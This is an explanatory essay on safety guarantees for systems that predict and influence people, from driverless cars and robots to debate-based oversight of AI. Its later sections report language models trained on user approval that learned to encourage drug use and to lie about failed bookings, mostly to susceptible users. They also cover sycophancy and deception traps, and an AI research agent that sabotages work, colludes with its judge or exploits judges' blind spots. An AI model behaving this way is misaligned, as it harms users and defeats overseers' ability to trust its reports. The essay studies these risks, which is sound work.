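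Cheng and colleagues used highD, a dataset made by filming traffic on German motorways with drones, and cut it into ten-second pieces. Given the first two seconds and the surrounding cars, each model had to predict a region that would contain the car's next movements with probability 1 − δ. The researchers then counted how often real cars left the region.

The test was deliberately easy. Every test situation had close matches in the training data. Each model also received the lane that the car would end up in, which a real system would have to guess. The region only had to hold for two seconds, on the assumption that a real car would have replanned by then.

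Even so, the Gaussian model, which describes deviations with a bell curve, was roughly accurate only for δ of 0.01 or more. Below that, cars left the region far more often than the model predicted. Combining up to four bell curves did not help. The regions were also too wide to be practical. At five standard deviations, a δ of about one in ten million, the region for a single car extended into the neighbouring lanes.

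The noisily rational model fails in the same way because it is equivalent to the Gaussian model in this setting. It makes each path's probability proportional to exp(β × value), which gives a bell curve when value falls with the square of the distance from the best path. Quantile regression assumes no particular shape and looks for a region that contains the right share of the recorded paths. It did better than the Gaussian model for δ above 0.1 but got worse quickly below that, because hardly any recorded paths lie far enough out to show where the boundary should be.

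With ten times as much data, the method was accurate down to a δ about ten times smaller. If this trend continues, reaching a δ of one in 100 million would take trillions of kilometres of recorded driving. For comparison, all the cars and trucks in the United States drove about 5 trillion kilometres in 2018. The projection extrapolates far beyond the data, but Cheng and colleagues note that a theoretical lower bound on the data needed grows in much the same way.

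Engineers often reach very low failure rates by combining independent parts. If two sensors fail independently, each once in 10,000 uses, they fail together once in 100 million. Cheng and colleagues point out that this does not work for predictions of people, because if one predictor fails to anticipate what a driver does, the other will probably fail too.

One proposed solution is to bring assumptions back as contracts that people must obey. For example, a driver must not pretend to yield to a merging car and then speed up to hit it. Learned models would predict what people do within those limits. With these contracts, a designer no longer needs to estimate how likely such deception is, but the guarantee doesn't cover anyone who encounters a deceptive driver.

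### Have newer models done better?

The need for trillions of kilometres applies to methods that assume nothing about the shape of the distribution. A designer who knows how quickly extreme behaviour becomes rarer could extrapolate from common events. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, propose such a shape. They trained a neural network to predict the mean and standard deviation of a vehicle's next acceleration. They then fitted a formula for the probability that the real acceleration is more than s standard deviations from the mean:

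(1 + s/a)^(1/k), where a is positive and k is negative.

The formula falls much more slowly than a Gaussian bell curve. In data from the United States, Europe and China, deviations of more than five standard deviations were on average about 71,000 times as common as the Gaussian predicted, but 0.88 times as common as the formula predicted. Chen and colleagues also report that traffic simulated with the formula crashes at rates consistent with real statistics.

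This is a big improvement, but most of the evidence is about events that are not very rare. When fitted to six German motorway sites, the formula puts between 0.5% and 3% of accelerations along the road beyond five standard deviations. A good fit for events with a probability of one in a hundred does not establish the shape of the distribution at one in 100 million. The crash rates are better evidence about rare events, although a simulator can produce the right number of crashes for the wrong reasons.

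Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, offers another way to extrapolate. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) describes how analysts collect near misses, measure how many seconds each was from a collision, and fit a curve to the most severe ones. Extending the curve to zero seconds gives the probability of a crash. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), this method has produced collision probabilities consistent with traffic statistics and required much less driving than conventional tests.

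The method treats a crash as a more extreme near miss, which may be wrong. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) notes that when a crash is imminent, some drivers brake, others swerve and others freeze. Ordinary near misses may therefore reveal little about the last second before a crash. A planner also can't use a crash rate for existing traffic to work out where the car beside it might go next.

Recent predictors of where people will go are still unreliable. *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell, 2026) tested several on four recorded crowd scenes. If a predictor is correct, its predicted three-standard-deviation region should contain about 99% of pedestrians' real positions. With the usual training, one well-known predictor's regions contained about 89% on average. Training designed to correct this raised the figure to 94%, but about five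 times as many positions still fell outside the region as should have.

They also put a simulated robot into the recorded crowds, where the pedestrians could not step out of its way. Its planner accepted an estimated collision probability of up to 0.2. Depending on the scene and predictor, the robot hit someone in 7% to 21% of runs with the new training, and in 5% to 29% with the old. A survey, *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), finds that researchers have paid much less attention to whether predictors' uncertainty estimates are right, and that current systems often underestimate uncertainty in new or interactive situations.

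### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction measures how wrong a predictor's past forecasts were and draws a region of matching size. It therefore works with any predictor, however poor, and doesn't require choosing the right distribution.

Suppose a predictor has forecast the paths of nine pedestrians, and the largest distance between each forecast and the real path, in metres, was

0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.4.

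The designer wants a radius that will contain the tenth pedestrian's whole path with probability at least 80%. To find it, the designer adds one to the number of recordings, multiplies by 0.8, rounds up if necessary, and takes the error with that rank. Ten times 0.8 is 8, so the radius is the eighth smallest error, 0.9 metres. The car then plans a route that stays at least this radius plus its usual safety margin away from the forecast path.

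The proof uses only the ranking of the errors. If the tenth pedestrian is like the other nine, the tenth error is equally likely to have any rank among the ten. It therefore has an 80% chance of being one of the eight smallest, in which case it is no larger than 0.9.

Every rank is equally likely if the ten errors are exchangeable, meaning that the same ten values are equally probable in any order. Independent observations from the same distribution are exchangeable, whatever that distribution is. The errors would not be exchangeable if nine came from walks in summer and the tenth from a walk on an icy pavement.

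The 80% is an average over the sets of nine recordings that the designer might have collected. An unlucky set gives too small a radius, and there is about a 7% chance that the radius will cover fewer than 60% of future pedestrians. More recordings reduce this risk. The 80% is also an average over people. If a fifth of pedestrians are children, a radius that covers 95% of adults and only 20% of children still covers 80% of pedestrians overall.

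Guaranteeing that failures are rare takes many recordings. With only nine errors, the rule for 95% coverage would use the tenth smallest, which does not exist, so the radius has to be infinite. Guaranteeing a failure rate of one in 100 million takes about 100 million recordings. As Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues point out, many real datasets are too small even to set aside the recordings that ordinary conformal prediction needs.

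### When pedestrians react to the car

Exchangeability also fails if the car changes its behaviour and people respond. Suppose the first nine pedestrians met a cautious car that stayed well away from them. With the new radius of 0.9 metres, the planner lets the car pass closer and faster. The tenth pedestrian may stop or jump back where the others walked on. The tenth error now comes from a different distribution, so it is no longer equally likely to take each rank from first to tenth, and the 80% figure is no longer justified.

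This is a policy-induced shift, a change in people's behaviour caused by a change in how the system behaves. Recording more pedestrians around the new car gives a new radius, but using that radius changes the car's behaviour again.

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, deal with this by allowing for the shift before it happens. Their method runs in rounds:

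1. Start with a radius so large that the first policy is safe.
2. Drive with the current policy and record how people move.
3. Use conformal prediction to find q, the radius that would have been enough for this policy.
4. Calculate the furthest that people's paths could shift because of the next policy, and add that distance to q.
5. Plan the next policy with this enlarged radius, and go back to step 2.

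Step 4 needs a limit on how strongly people react. If no command to the car changes by more than a certain amount, nobody's path may shift by more than β_T times that amount. (This β_T has nothing to do with the β of the noisily rational model.) The calculation is circular, because the next policy depends on the radius and the radius depends on the next policy. A computer can search for a radius that satisfies both. A quicker way is to assume a second limit, on how much the planner's commands change for each metre of change in the radius. Multiplying the two limits gives κ, the most that people's paths can shift, in metres, for each metre of change in the radius. If the current radius is r and q is smaller, the next radius is

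(q + κ × r) / (1 + κ).

For example, let r be 2 metres, q be 0.8 metres and κ be 0.25. The next radius is 1.04 metres. This is 0.96 metres less than before, so people's paths may shift by up to 0.24 metres, and 0.8 + 0.24 is 1.04. If the designer had used 0.8 metres instead, the radius would have shrunk by 1.2 metres and people's paths could have shifted by up to 0.3 metres, so the new radius might have been too small.

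Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove that each new policy meets the safety target unless the recordings happen to be unrepresentative. Their experiments set the target at 90% and allowed a 5% chance of unrepresentative recordings in each round. Over twenty rounds, the proof guarantees at least about a 36% chance that the recordings are representative every time. They also prove that the radius settles if κ is below 1/3. Above that, the safety guarantee for each new policy still applies if the assumptions hold, but the proof no longer ensures that the radius will settle.

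### Results without real people

The first experiment simulated a car and a pedestrian who moves away from it. The researchers deliberately used a predictor that ignored this reaction. With 1,000 recordings per round, the radius shrank from its safe starting value to about 0.78 (no unit given), and coverage stayed at the 90% target. When they recalibrated each round without the extra allowance, coverage fell to nearly zero in the early rounds and recovered only once the radius had stabilised. When they calibrated only on a pedestrian who did not react, the radius was about 0.54 and coverage also fell to nearly zero.

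Collisions can still be few when coverage is low, because a pedestrian who leaves the predicted region by stepping away from the car is safer than predicted. But the proof of safety no longer applies, so the designer needs another way to find out which direction people tend to move.

The second experiment involved one simulated quadcopter drone flying among five others. The radius shrank from 8 metres to about 1, with coverage above 90%. There were no collisions with this method or with the simpler ones. The researchers explain that the other quadcopters had learned to fly among cautious neighbours, so their behaviour hardly changed. The experiment used a κ of 0.6, above the limit of 1/3 in the convergence proof.

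Neither experiment involved real people. The simulated pedestrian follows a smooth formula, in which a small change in the car's position normally causes a small change in the pedestrian's speed. Real people also make abrupt decisions. If a car brakes slightly later, someone who was about to cross may wait instead. At a walking speed of 1.5 metres per second, the two possible positions are 4.5 metres apart after three seconds. Any β_T that covers such large responses to small changes would be very large, and the method could then barely reduce the radius.

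Even for smooth reactions, the theoretical limit grows exponentially with the length of the plan. A difference that grows by 10% at each step is about 117 times as large after fifty steps. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues therefore suggest estimating the limits from the largest reactions seen in tests. People may exceed the largest value observed, as with the braking limit taken from the Aachen drone video. Statistical methods can turn such estimates into upper bounds with a stated confidence, but only under further assumptions about the data.

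### Recalibrating until the radius settles

Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, also recalibrate in rounds, but without enlarging the radius to allow for the next change. They start with no allowance for prediction errors, record what happens, and calculate a new radius. To avoid sudden changes, they take a weighted average of the old and new radii, with 80% or 90% of the weight on the new one. They repeat this until the radius barely changes.

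The guarantee covers only the end point, where the policy no longer changes people's behaviour, so people are unprotected in the earlier rounds. In one series with two simulated vehicles, 42.5% of first-round runs ended in a collision. On a real street, that rate would rule the method out unless the designer started from a safe radius, as Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues do.

The table gives the percentage of predictions that missed, meaning that a vehicle's real position was outside the region.

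| Method | Two vehicles (target: at most 15) | Three vehicles (target: at most 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrating once | 0.3 | 40.4 |
| Recalibrating in rounds | 12.4 | 11.0 |
| Recalibrating and retraining the predictor | 4.1 | 7.1 |

Calibrating only once failed in opposite ways with two and three vehicles. With two, the regions were far too large, and some runs ended in deadlock. With three, the regions missed four times as often as intended, although only 2.3% of runs had a collision. A policy-induced shift can therefore make a system too cautious or too bold, and the designer cannot use the original data to tell which.

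Recalibrating in rounds brought the miss rate close to the target. Retraining the predictor as well gave the best results, with the vehicle reaching its goal safely in 97% of runs in both settings.

The proof that the process settles down requires any change in behaviour to shrink with each round. Binny and Dixit measure how much the radius changes when behaviour changes and how much behaviour changes when the radius changes, and the product of these two sensitivities must be below 1. With three vehicles and no retraining, the radii started to change again when the researchers continued past their stopping point. They conclude that the end point was unstable, which suggests that the condition did not hold. All of these vehicles were computer programs, so the experiments do not show whether the condition would hold for people.

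Both methods replace an assumption about what people do with an assumed limit on how strongly they react. This can be useful because the designer no longer has to know the distribution of people's movements. But ordinary traffic recordings provide little information about the reaction limit. Estimating it requires changing the car's behaviour and observing how people respond, including in situations where a strong reaction could be dangerous.

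In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) take another approach for changes that the system can observe, such as denser traffic. They train a model to generate artificial encounters for the current conditions, calibrate on those encounters, and enlarge the radius to allow for differences between artificial and real behaviour. The designer has to assume a maximum size for these differences, and the tests again took place only in a simulator.

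The two methods that recalibrate in rounds also assume that people's way of reacting stays the same from round to round. If pedestrians learn over several months that the car always stops for them, a radius based on last spring's recordings may be wrong even if nobody has changed the car.

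## What if the system changes how people behave?

An assumption about how people behave can be true when a system launches and false a year later if people change their behavior in response to the system. For example, pedestrians may start stepping in front of driverless cars once they learn that the cars always stop for them.

*Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians* (Şahin, Hemesath and Boll, 2022) uses hypothetical numbers to illustrate why pedestrians might start stepping out in front of driverless cars. A pedestrian gains 1 point by crossing while the car yields, loses 1 by waiting, and loses 1,000 in a crash. Crossing is then worth more than waiting only if the chance that the car yields is above 99.8%. Few people would trust a human driver that much. But suppose a pedestrian initially thinks driverless cars are equally likely to yield at any rate from 0 to 100%. After seeing n cars all yield,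 this pedestrian should put the chance that the next one yields at (n + 1)/(n + 2), which passes 99.8% after about 500 cars. A safety test in the first week would therefore record pedestrians behaving more carefully than they might a few months later.

In 2016, Adam Millard-Ball of UC Santa Cruz used game theory to study streets full of driverless cars. The university reported that pedestrians might end up with "the run of the place".

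### How exploitation spreads

*Rethinking Safe Control in the Presence of Self-Seeking Humans* (Zhang, AL-Sunni and colleagues, 2022) models this change with evolutionary game theory, which studies how successful strategies spread through a population. Human drivers repeatedly meet automated cars on a narrow road with gravel on both sides. Each party either gives way or pushes ahead. If both give way, they slow down and pass each other on the paved part. If only one gives way, it has to drive slowly on the gravel. The table shows one of the paper's four simulated cases. Each cell gives the human driver's payoff, which is distance covered minus fuel, followed by the expected number of crashes per 100,000 encounters.

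| | Automated car gives way | Automated car pushes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Driver gives way | 65.5; 78 | 17.9; 109 |
| Driver pushes ahead | 96.8; 109 | −69.2; 147 |

Drivers in the model respond only to the payoffs, because crashes are too rare for anyone to learn the risk from experience. Against a car that always gives way, pushing ahead earns 96.8 instead of 65.5, so more and more drivers do it. One of the paper's three learning rules has drivers copy others who did better. If a share s of drivers give way, s then changes at the rate

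s × (1 − s) × (payoff from giving way − payoff from pushing ahead).

The last factor is −31.3, so s falls towards zero. Zhang and colleagues prove that any mixture of their three rules has the same result.

If 90% of drivers give way at launch, as in the paper's simulation, the table implies 81 crashes per 100,000 encounters. Once every driver pushes ahead, there are 109, about a third more. A worst-case guarantee does not prevent this increase. The cautious car keeps a safe distance from the other car however the other driver behaves, but it does so by leaving the paved road, and in this simulation the crashes happen on the gravel.

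The car can discourage drivers from pushing ahead by sometimes refusing to give way. If it gives way with probability p, a driver's expected payoff is 65.5p + 17.9(1 − p) for giving way and 96.8p − 69.2(1 − p) for pushing ahead. The two payoffs are equal when p is about 74%. At that rate, drivers gain nothing by pushing ahead instead of giving way, and if they all give way, there are 86 crashes per 100,000 encounters.

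A fixed rate of 74% would be fragile, though. If the designer set it slightly too high, every driver would still learn to push ahead, the car would sometimes do the same, and there would be about 119 crashes, more than if the car always gave way. Zhang and colleagues therefore propose a method that adjusts the rate, giving way less often when more drivers push ahead. They prove that in their model the method reaches the best combined payoff available within a chosen risk limit.

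In the table's case, this method is less safe at first, with about 93 crashes per 100,000 under the paper's settings, against 81 for the car that always gives way. A comparison at launch would therefore favour the design that ends up worse. The method also exposes considerate drivers to extra risk to discourage the others, which a regulator might reasonably refuse to allow.

Exploitation does not always increase the risk. In two of the four cases, always giving way was the safest policy in the long run, even though every driver learned to push ahead. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a road with falling rocks, where a pushy driver settles who goes first, so both cars get away sooner. No people took part in the study, and the model includes only two strategies, which neither side can change during an encounter.

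### How people treat driverless cars

Şahin and colleagues used virtual reality to test whether pedestrians behave differently around automated vehicles. The 36 participants, whose average age was 25, delivered pizzas across a busy road and could earn a little more by crossing through a gap in the traffic instead of waiting. The average chance of crossing was 26% when the next vehicle had a human driver and 73% when it was automated.

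Participants could also signal to human drivers, who stopped half the time. When the researchers compared only decisions with equal crash risk, the difference disappeared (72% for human drivers and 71% for automated cars). People seem to have exploited the car's caution, and would probably treat a human driver the same way if they were equally sure the driver would stop.

The chance of crossing also depended on other people. It was 38% for a participant alone at the kerb, 74% when another pedestrian set off across the road, and 16% when a police officer was present. A city can therefore partly control the incentives that drive exploitation. The experiment shows that people will exploit a cautious car, but it lasted about half an hour and nobody could get hurt, so it doesn't show how the habit develops over months.

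Reports from real streets are consistent with this. Şahin and colleagues cite a field study in which people deliberately stepped in front of a car that only appeared to be driverless. Passengers interviewed for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) described cars so cautious that other vehicles cut in front of them, with one saying, "It keeps letting others go."

At least one company has responded by making its cars less cautious. In NPR's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), the reporter Katherine Bindley recalled that Waymo cars would always let the other driver go when both reached a four-way stop together. Waymo has since made its cars "confidently assertive", and a manager told her that cars that are too passive can disrupt traffic. Planetizen's *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* describes a columnist who recorded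 more than a dozen Waymo cars in a week failing to stop for him at a crossing. Waymo told him that its software tries to predict whether a pedestrian will cross.

Changes in how people behave around a system can create new dangers. Someone who has watched 500 cars yield may step out in front of the first one that doesn't, and the designer can't predict how often that will happen from recordings made around the old, cautious cars.

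*Walking with Robots* (2026) reviews video studies in which people cleared space for robots and adapted to their movements instead of taking advantage of them. It also describes a "halting problem", in which a self-driving car stops and nobody can tell whether it is yielding. None of these reports measures how often people exploit cautious machines, or whether they do so more with experience, so the size of the effect in real traffic is unknown.

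### Influencing people on purpose

A robot can also change people's behaviour deliberately. Suppose a robot and a person are reaching for objects on a table that holds two mugs and two bottles. If the robot moves decisively towards a bottle, the person may take a mug, and both finish sooner. But if the person wants that bottle and doesn't give way, they collide.

Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy (2024), in *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games*, let the robot try this only while it has a safe way out. In a reach-avoid game, the robot has to reach a goal as well as avoid failure. Let g(x) be positive in states that count as failures, and let l(x) be zero or negative where the robot has reached a goal. Then

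V(x) = max{ g(x), min{ l(x), min over the robot's moves, max over the person's moves, of V(next state) } }.

Low values are good here, unlike in the collision-avoidance game. V(x) is at or below zero only if the robot is not in a failure state now and either has reached a goal or has a move that keeps V at or below zero, no matter what the person does next.

The method accounts for the robot's influence on the person by limiting the moves that the person may make. A neural network predicts several ways the person might respond to the robot's current plan. The method drops the responses to which the network gives too low a probability, and uses the most extreme movements in the rest as limits. Within those limits, the person in the game is still an opponent who tries to make the robot fail. The robot can therefore count on the person moving aside only if they do so in every remaining response.

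These limits covered about 40% of the physically possible range of movement when the network had access to the robot's plan, and about 62% when it didn't. The table shows the results of 1,000 simulated trials for each method.

| Method | Collisions | Robot reached a goal | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety method | 28.5% | 71.5% | 3.5 |
| Worst case, no predictions | 1.4% | 97.0% | 2.6 |
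| Predictions that ignore the robot's plan | 1.5% | 98.0% | 2.5 |
| Predictions that use the robot's plan | 1.9% | 98.1% | 1.9 |

Using influence made the robot about a quarter faster. Its collision rate was slightly higher than the worst-case method's, but the difference (19 collisions against 14) could easily be due to chance.

Pandya and colleagues then tested the robot with simulated people that the network had not seen in training. With a stubborn person who never changed their mind, the collision rate was 1.8%, because the robot detected this and chose another object. The rate rose to 3.8% with a person who always went for whichever object the robot seemed to be targeting. That person's movements could fall outside the predicted limits, where the guarantee doesn't apply.

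Even the worst-case method had collisions, although a correctly solved game would rule them out. A learning algorithm only approximated V, in a problem with up to 39 variables, and Pandya and colleagues leave verifying the result to future work. Their game also covers only a single encounter. Someone who works beside this robot every day may learn that it backs off whenever they refuse to move, and become stubborn. In these simulations that would make little difference, since the robot was just as safe with the stubborn person and took 2.0 seconds on average instead of 1.9.

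### Training on approval

The robot's designers decided what it could influence and measured failure by collisions. A language model trained to win its users' approval may learn to influence them in ways nobody intended, and its developers measure its success in training by how those users respond.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. They simulated users with language models (in most settings, the original Llama model), collected the equivalent of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, trained the chatbot on them, and repeated the process. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a temptation such as drug use and approved if it encouraged them to give in. In another, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking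 failed and the user could not see the failure.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The therapy chatbot learned to encourage drug use and violence, and the booking assistant learned to tell users that their booking had succeeded. Models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful.

At first every simulated user rewarded this behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy, so the researchers made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions, even when the descriptions did not call them gullible, and to behave harmfully only with them.

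A system can earn the most approval by answering harmfully only to susceptible users. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of users are susceptible. A responsible answer wins approval from 80% of ordinary users and 20% of susceptible ones, while a harmful answer wins it from 10% and 90%. Always answering responsibly then earns 78.8% approval, always answering harmfully earns 11.6%, and answering harmfully only to the susceptible users earns 80.2%.

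The bound P(harm) ≤ δ + η often overstates the risk because most departures from the human model are harmless. But training for approval selects for behavior that exploits these departures, and may make nearly all of them harmful.

Such harm is also hard to detect. If 2% of users are susceptible, a random sample of 100 conversations has a 13% chance of including none of them. The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

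Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, and neither was reliable. Adding ordinary safety examples, even when they made up three quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, though it improved test scores. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. But in the booking setting, the assistant stopped lying about bookings and began talking users out of travelling, which is harder to spot.

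The users were simulated, so the experiment doesn't show how many real people would reward such behaviour. Williams and colleagues point to concurrent work by Wen and colleagues, in which models trained on feedback from real annotators learned to mislead them about factual and programming questions. A model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will rate it, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many annotators share, whereas users reveal far more about themselves.

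A milder form of the problem has appeared in a commercial product. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users. The company later said it believed that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed to the flattery.

### A mistake that confirms itself

In these experiments, harmful answers did earn more approval. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Epistemic Traps* that a misspecified model of humans can lead a system to settle into sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, even when honesty would earn more approval.

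Their system either agrees with a user's mistake or corrects it. It assumes that if people approve of agreement with probability θ, they approve of correction with probability 1 − θ. In reality the two rates are independent. Call them a for agreement and h for honesty. If the system agrees in a share s of its conversations, the value of θ that best fits its experience is

θ = s × a + (1 − s) × (1 − h),

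and it prefers to agree whenever θ is above 0.5.

Suppose the approval rate is 60% when a system always agrees (a) and 80% when it is always honest (h). If the system starts out agreeing, it estimates that honesty would earn only 40% approval, so it keeps agreeing. If it starts out honest, it estimates that agreeing would earn only 20%, so it stays honest. Its starting behavior therefore determines which one it settles on. If both approval rates are below 50%, the system keeps switching, because its estimate for the alternative is always higher. It is certain to settle on honesty only if h is above 50% and a is below 50%.

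The paper treats deception similarly. In its example, honesty scores 10 points, successful deception 100, and getting caught −100, so deception has the higher expected score if the chance of getting caught is below 45%. A system that rules out any chance above 10% will keep deceiving no matter how often it is caught.

Xu and colleagues tested six language models, including GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek-V3.2. When the researchers varied the approval rates, the models' choices broadly followed the predicted pattern. In the deception game, models with overconfident beliefs deceived almost every time, even when they were nearly certain to be caught, while models with pessimistic beliefs almost never did, even when there was no risk.

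The mathematics is sound, but "structural necessities" is too strong a term for such failures, because the trap depends on assuming that the two approval rates add up to one. A system that estimated the rates separately, and occasionally tried both answers, would learn that honest answers get more approval. The paper also proves that a system with a correct model becomes sycophantic whenever agreement gets more approval, so a wrong model is not needed to explain Williams and colleagues' results.

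The experiments are also weaker evidence than they look. The models learned only from a record of recent results in their prompts, not through training. In the deception game, the prompts also told them what to believe about the risk, so a model that ignored the results may have been following instructions.

Xu and colleagues recommend designing systems that cannot form the beliefs that make deception attractive. They also criticise guaranteed safe AI for checking a fixed policy against a world model that may be wrong, when a system that keeps learning may later settle on an unsafe policy. The point about continued learning is fair, but the verifier's world model can differ from the system's own beliefs, so a system with mistaken beliefs could still fail the check.

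The paper's most useful idea is that a system's behaviour can generate the data that support its mistake. This could also happen on the narrow road, where a car that always gives way will meet more and more pushy drivers. Its designers may then conclude that people are naturally aggressive and that the car needs to be even more cautious.

### When a response stops being evidence

A proof can allow for the system's influence on people when harm is defined independently of their opinions. Whether two arms collide doesn't depend on what the person thinks of the robot, so the designers could include the robot's effect on the person in the human model and check for collisions. They could do the same for drivers who learn to push ahead, provided the model describes how they learn.

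Approval is different because the system may be influencing the measurement itself. Suppose half of a system's answers are good, and users approve of 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. An approved answer then has a 75% chance of being good. If training teaches the system to make bad answers equally convincing, users approve of 90% of those too. An approved answer then has only a 50% chance of being good, the same as any other answer, and collecting more ratings would not change that.

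An off switch is also less reliable when the machine can influence what the person believes. In the off-switch game, the person's error rate is fixed, and the machine learns from whether they press the switch. But someone who believes a failed booking succeeded has no reason to press it. If the machine's own messages created that belief, it cannot take their not pressing the switch as a sign that all is well.

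An independent check can provide evidence that doesn't depend on the user's judgement. For example, an airline's records show whether a booking exists, regardless of how satisfied the customer is. There may be no such record for a long technical argument or advice about a difficult decision, so the only available check may be the judgement of someone the system can influence.

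## Can a guarantee rest on human judges who make mistakes?

Debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check for themselves. Two systems argue about the answer, a person decides which is right, and training rewards the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, who proposed it in 2018, hoped each system would expose the flaws in the other's case, so that people could judge answers they could not have worked out alone.

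For example, a company might want to know whether a large program is safe to run. One system, Alice, answers yes and supports this with ten smaller claims, such as that the program never deletes a customer's files. A second system, Bob, picks the claim that looks weakest. Alice supports that claim with ten smaller ones, and Bob picks again. After six rounds, a human judge can settle the disputed claim by reading a few lines of code. Alice wins if the judge accepts it. The judge checks only one of the million claims at the bottom of the full argument.

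Honest arguments should win because of the logical links between claims. If Alice's answer follows from the ten claims but is false, at least one of the ten must be false, and Bob can pick it. Bob can do the same in every round, so the judge eventually sees a false claim and rejects it. If the answer is true, Alice can support it with true claims in every round. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) compares this to Go, where a single game between strong players is evidence about which moves were best, even though it follows only one of the possible lines of play.

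Theorists have proved that if both debaters have unlimited computing power, play perfectly and can cross-examine each other, debate can settle any question in a class called NEXP while keeping the judge's work manageable. This class includes questions whose proofs may be exponentially longer than the question.

The theorem's guarantee assumes that the human judge gets the small questions right, which is demanding when there are so many of them. If the judge would wrongly reject one of the million true claims in the example, Bob can win by steering the debate towards it. Good debaters will therefore look for the judge's mistakes.

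Random mistakes do little damage. A judge who picks the wrong side one time in ten, whatever the question, still gives the honest debater a 90% chance of winning, so training still favours honesty. But if nearly everyone gets a certain question wrong, training rewards whichever debater exploits that mistake.

Real debaters also have limited computing power, which creates a problem even with a perfect judge. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, describes OpenAI's early trials with human debaters, in which dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language or arguments whose flaws were hard to find. If neither debater can find the flaw in a long argument, the honest one cannot show it to the judge. In a newer version, prover-estimator debate, one debater assigns a probability to each of the other's claims instead of searching for the flaw. Its designers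 believe this makes such arguments a losing strategy, but the method gives an answer only if small changes in the probabilities would not alter the result. The agenda lists testing it with human participants as future work.

### A safety case built on debate

Buhl and colleagues, who work at the institute, set out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. They imagine an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by faking results. The agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. The developer has to defend four claims:

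1. Training has brought the debaters close to a point where neither could do noticeably better with a different policy.
2. At any such point, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. This share stays small during use, because the company keeps judging the system's output by debate and retraining it.
4. Mistakes at this rate cannot add up to unacceptable harm.

The first claim fails if a system avoids trying arguments that training would reward, perhaps to keep people from learning about them. Buhl and colleagues do not yet know how to rule this out reliably.

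The second claim is the one that relies on human answers. Nobody can check directly whether the system's answers are true, so the developer compares the debate with an imaginary exhaustive one, in which a judge examines every claim and counterclaim. The developer has to show that the real debate gives nearly the same results as the exhaustive one, and that the exhaustive one is usually right. If the judges share a bias, the answers could be wrong even if the two debates give nearly the same results.

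In the sketch, a model that simulates human judges decides the debates. This requires assuming limits on people's systematic error and on the simulation's systematic departure from what people would say. If people are wrong on 2% of the questions and the simulation disagrees with them on another 3%, up to 5% of the verdicts may be wrong.

Trial debates on questions with known answers, for instance in mathematics, could provide evidence of how well people judge. Buhl and colleagues list several defeaters, which are doubts that would break a step of the safety case if they proved true. Good judgement in mathematics may not carry over to questions that nobody can verify. People may have biases that no one has noticed. It is unclear how much systematic error is acceptable. Another defeater is that the simulated judge might deliberately misrepresent human judgement, possibly in collusion with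 the system it is judging.

The third and fourth claims depend on the same judges. Retraining cannot correct a mistake that the judges keep making, and how much harm can build up depends on the type of mistake. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in each run, 0.1% of its actions are bad, and sabotage requires ten bad actions in one run. If bad actions occur independently, about one run in ten million has ten or more. But the average is also one bad action per run if every tenth run has ten and the rest have none. An agent that found a blind spot in its judges could produce that pattern by exploiting it repeatedly. Buhl and colleagues recognise that the remaining errors might be coordinated, and they assume that each one does as much harm as it can. Even so, a small expected number of errors is not enough for the fourth claim without some limit on how they cluster.

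They conclude that nobody can make a strong case of this kind with current techniques, and expect getting good human input to be among the hardest parts.

### Letting one debater overwrite some answers

One remedy they suggest is to let debaters block questions on which people are likely to be biased. Geoffrey Irving, a co-author of the sketch, has worked out a version of this. He treats the human as an oracle H, which takes a question and returns a probability for each possible answer, since people do not always answer the same question in the same way. His assumption is that

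H is wrong on at most a share ε of the questions drawn from μ,

where μ is a distribution over questions. Nobody has to know which questions people get wrong.

Bob then chooses a set of questions that makes up at most a share ε of μ. Whenever the debate reaches a question in this set, Bob may replace the human's answer with any other. If Alice is defending a false claim, Bob can choose exactly the questions that people get wrong and correct the answers, so the debate proceeds as if the judge made no mistakes. If Alice's claim is true, Bob can use the same power to attack it. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win if and only if some argument for her claim survives an ε share of errors.

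The rule therefore protects against false claims but also rejects some true ones, possibly many. One commenter imagined replacing the human with an oracle that can correctly answer whether any given computer program will ever stop. The questions relevant to a single program are a tiny fraction of all such questions, so Bob could overwrite the answers to all of them, and Alice could not use the oracle to prove anything about that program. Similarly, if a narrow scientific subject accounts for 0.1% of μ and ε is 1%, Bob can overwrite every human answer about it.

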